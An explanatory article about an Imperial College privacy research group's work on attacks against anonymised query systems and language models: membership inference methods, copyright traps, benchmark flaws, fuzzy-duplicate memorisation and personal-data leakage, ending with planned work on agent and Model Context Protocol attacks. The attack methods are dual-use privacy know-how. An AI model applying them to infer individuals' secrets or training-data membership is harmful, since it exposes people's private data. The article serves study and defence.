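Their program tries to discover a yes-or-no secret about one person, such as a diagnosis, from a system that only answers counting questions. It begins with many sets of questions. Each question requires, excludes or ignores each of the target's known details. To score a set, the program builds practice datasets in which the target's secret is random, puts the questions to its own copy of the system, and trains a classifier to predict the secret from the answers. It keeps the sets that work best, changes them slightly and tries again, without needing a description of how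 the system adds noise.

The program did as well as the best human-designed attacks, and sometimes much better, on Diffix, on a generic system and on TableBuilder, the Australian statistics office's tool for census tables. The researchers examined its attacks and found that most of the gain seemed to come from exploiting known weaknesses more effectively. The study is therefore better evidence that a computer can do the experts' work than that it can find new kinds of flaw. A paper on a faster successor, QueryCheetah, won a distinguished paper award at a computer security conference in 2024.

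The approach works on any system that an attacker can copy, feed with practice data and query, including a trained AI model. An attacker can train similar models with and without a person's record and learn how their outputs differ. Cretu and her co-authors noted that their method could extend to membership inference.

In 2023 and 2024 the group applied such inference to synthetic data generated by models and to trained models themselves. The paper *Achilles' Heels* was about identifying the records most at risk when someone publishes synthetic data. Another paper examined whether a model reveals correlations in its training data. According to the AI Security and Privacy Lab, the International AI Safety Report 2025 cites *Achilles' Heels*, and the European Data Protection Board cites the other paper in an opinion on personal data and AI models.

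### How a membership inference attack works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Training raises the probability of the tokens that come next in the training texts. An attacker can therefore look for texts that the model predicts unusually well to work out which ones it was trained on.

The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −log(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. If every correct token had a probability of one in ten, the loss would be about 2.3. Better predictions give a lower loss. The simplest attack classifies a text as a "member", meaning that it was in the training data, if its loss is below a threshold.

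To find out how well this works, a researcher needs texts whose status is already known. Here are invented losses for eight of them:

| | Loss of each text |
| --- | --- |
| Members | 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 3.5 |
| Non-members | 2.4, 2.9, 3.3, 3.6 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the attack correctly identifies two of the four members, a true positive rate of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 3.0 identifies three members but flags two non-members. Lowering it to 2.2 still identifies two members and flags no non-members. Avoiding false positives would matter a great deal to someone planning to sue.

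The AUC summarises all possible thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member. Here, the member has the lower loss in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A low loss may only mean that a text is easy to predict, as a standard legal notice would be. One refinement, the ratio attack, divides the loss by another model's loss on the same text. A text that both models predict well then no longer looks like training data.

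### Books and copyright traps

Authors usually want to know whether a developer trained a model on their whole book, since the model could have picked up a few famous lines from other websites. In 2024, Meeus and his co-authors published an attack that tries to detect whether a whole document was in a model's training data. They tested it on OpenLLaMA, a language model with public training data, using academic papers and old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Some of these documents were in the training data, and the rest were added to the same sources after the model's release. The researchers matched the original publication dates of the two sets of books, between 1850 and 1910, to make them comparable.

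The attack fed each document to the model in pieces, summarised the probabilities the model gave to all the document's tokens, and passed the summary to a classifier. Its AUC was 0.86 for books and 0.68 for papers, according to a later review, *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024).

In the group's other study from that year, on copyright traps, the owner of a text takes a more active part by planting an invented passage in it. The passage might be hidden on a web page so that readers won't see it but software gathering training data will still collect it. If a new model predicts the passage suspiciously well, its developer probably trained it on the page.

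The researchers planted traps of up to 100 tokens in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated the traps with Llama 2, so they could produce any number of similar passages to keep out of the training data as non-members. When Meeus and colleagues later tested these traps, the ratio attack had an AUC of 0.54 for traps repeated 10 times, 0.62 for 100 times and 0.70 for 1,000 times. An owner would therefore need to repeat a trap many times, and even then a single trap would be weak evidence.

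### A flaw in the tests

The group helped to expose a serious problem with the document study. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") reviews research on membership inference against language models. At least ten new attacks had appeared in about a year, and most of their inventors had tested them as Meeus had, using members from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it.

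Texts from different periods differ in ways unrelated to the model. If only the non-members mention 2023, anyone can separate the two groups by looking for that year. To measure this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on how often words appeared in each text, without using the language model. The table compares its AUC with that of the original attacks, which used the model.

| Dataset | Word counts alone | Original attack |
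| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia articles on events | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Copyrighted books | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| The group's Project Gutenberg books | over 0.99 | 0.86 |
| The group's academic papers | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are the data from the group's own 2024 study. Matching the books' publication dates had not been enough, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard wording it adds to the beginning and end of each file. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book reduced the AUC only to 0.89. Recently added books contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs. In the papers, the best clues were years in the citations.

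When word counts alone score highly, an attack's own score is impossible to interpret, though the attack may still detect something. Meeus and colleagues therefore repeated the document attack on papers that a model's developers had divided at random into training and test sets, and it barely beat chance. The original score of 0.86 is not good evidence that OpenLLaMA had memorised books.

The result was the same for shorter passages. On random splits of the Pile, a public training dataset, none of the attacks the researchers tried on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, including five recent attacks, did significantly better than guessing. Another team had already raised suspicions about the problem, and a third published a similar word-count test within the same week.

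The review's main recommendation is to let chance decide which texts are members, ideally before training begins. It suggests four benchmarks:

- short passages from the Pile's random split, after removing non-members that largely repeat the training data
- the copyright traps in CroissantLLM
- whole academic papers from the Pile's random split
- papers from just before and just after OpenLLaMA's cut-off, so that the two groups have little time to diverge

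Removing repeated text is difficult. In one sample of Wikipedia articles, nearly a third of the seven-word sequences in the non-members also appeared in the training data, which makes it unclear what counts as a "non-member". But if researchers delete every non-member with much overlap, the remaining ones are unusual enough that word counts can pick them out again. The traps avoid this problem because they are unique. However, according to the review, testing with them may overstate the danger to ordinary text, since they are stranger than normal writing and appear far more often.

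The review won the best paper award at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning. It left open whether the attacks had failed because they were too weak or because there was little to find.

### Stronger attacks and fairer tests

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using an attack that was too expensive for almost anyone to run. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind or other universities, but it included Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye from Imperial.

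The attack requires many reference models, which are built like the target but trained on different random halves of the same pool of text. About half of them were therefore trained on any given passage. The attacker compares the target's loss on the passage with the losses of the models that were trained on it and of those that weren't, then decides which group the target resembles. The researchers used 128 reference models for each attack and trained more than 4,000 models in all, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

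This attack clearly beat guessing. When models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70, and the largest model was among the hardest to attack. Repeating the training data made the attack more accurate, raising the AUC for one model from 0.57 to 0.80 after ten passes.

Detecting that a text was in a model's training data proved easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. The researchers then estimated how many attempts it would take to make the model reproduce them from their opening words. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

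Attacks that need less computing still do badly in a fair test. For the benchmark *CheckMIABench* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues took models that had been saved partway through training. Developers normally shuffle their data first, so the texts used before and soon after that point come from the same mixture. Word counts could not separate the two sets. Six published attacks also failed to separate them on models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, with no AUC significantly above 0.5. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to include the reference-model attack.

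Together, the two studies suggest that training a model once on an ordinary text leaves a faint trace, which can sometimes be detected by someone with the resources to train dozens of similar models. An author who wants to check for one book doesn't have those resources. Neither study tested a model close in size to today's commercial ones.

### Mosaic memory

Another weakness of copyright traps was that developers often remove repeated passages from their training data to save effort and reduce memorisation, and a 100-token passage that appears 1,000 times is easy to find. For the first version of *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye changed a few words in every copy. They trained CroissantLLM further on books that contained ten copies of each trap. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 when four of the about 100 tokens in each copy were changed. It was 0.59 with only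 one copy, so the altered copies clearly increased the model's memorisation of the original.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye measured how much each altered copy of a passage, or fuzzy duplicate, contributes to memorization. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and chose at random which to plant in a collection of public-domain books. Each planted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. They trained four existing models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI on the books, and ran a membership inference attack on the original passages.

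Next, they repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies to find how many produced the same AUC. For example, if an original and its nine fuzzy duplicates had the same effect as seven exact copies, the nine duplicates would match six exact copies, so each would have about two-thirds the effect of an exact copy.

When Shilov and colleagues replaced 10 of the 100 tokens, a fuzzy duplicate was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it was worth 0.13 to 0.19. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), gives a wider range of 60% to 80% for text with 10% of its content modified, which also covers other edits, including insertions and changes of order. Insertions reduce a duplicate's worth less than replacements do. With one random token inserted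 after every 20, a duplicate was worth 0.83 of an exact copy.

The models' memory depended much more on exact wording than on meaning. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised a duplicate's value only from 0.54 to 0.65. Full paraphrases had values between 0.13 and 0.34, which were higher when they kept more of the original phrases. The researchers found this surprising in systems that can reason and translate.

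This finding may not hold for larger models. The four models in the main experiment each had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the researchers continued training existing models rather than training them from scratch. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

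The usual cleaning methods look for exact repetition, so they can miss near-copies. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the dataset for similar ones. Scaling up to the whole dataset, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 fuzzy duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which repeat the same template but change the name and a few facts.

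A stricter method deletes any run of 50 tokens that appears elsewhere. The researchers estimate that about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates of each sequence would survive this at a distance of 20 edits, and each would still add noticeably to memorisation. Deleting shorter runs would catch more of them but would also damage useful documents. These figures are for sequences that were already very common, so they don't show how many fuzzy duplicates a typical private letter or medical note would have.

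Developers who clean their data to protect privacy should therefore look for near-matches as well as exact ones. So should those who remove test questions from training data, since a model trained on slightly altered versions may get an inflated score. The finding also helps people who set copyright traps, because they can vary each copy enough to avoid being removed by the usual filters.

### Whether personal data really leak

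The main experiments used invented passages, although the headline of Imperial's announcement is about personal data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, looked for real e-mail addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They argue that earlier studies had counted many correct guesses as leaks. If a prompt contains someone's full name, a model can often produce the right address by putting a dot between the first and last names and adding "@gmail.com". It can do this even for people who were never in its training data.

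The team measured how much of each address or number was already present in the prompt. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed about 1% of e-mail addresses when given the 100 tokens that preceded each one in the training data. In those cases the prompt already contained 90% of the address on average, by the team's measure of overlap. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues restricted the test to prompts with few such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

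This is a good reason to doubt claims that models routinely reveal people's contact details. It doesn't contradict mosaic memory, because the two teams measured different things. Luo's team tested whether a model would produce a real person's details, most of which had probably appeared only a few times. Shilov's team planted each passage ten times and mainly tested whether it left a detectable trace, though they also found that fuzzy duplicates made passages easier to extract.

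Luo's team studied only the first stage of training, which uses general web text, and considered only attackers who could see nothing but a model's outputs. Companies may later train a model on smaller collections of medical records or customer conversations, often going over the same data more than once. Because repetition matters so much in the group's experiments, this later training seems more likely to cause a serious leak.

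### A new name

The group announced its new name on 17 November 2025 without giving a reason, but by then most of its new papers were about AI models.

The AI Security and Privacy Lab now divides its work into privacy and confidentiality, security and safety, and the effects of AI on society, including whether pricing algorithms could collude. It also tests how well language models' defences withstand determined attackers.

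A major focus of the lab is agents, AI systems that can take actions for their users. It is studying the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and tools, to see what new attacks and kinds of misuse the protocol makes possible. The lab also wants to know how these risks change as agents become more capable and more widely used.
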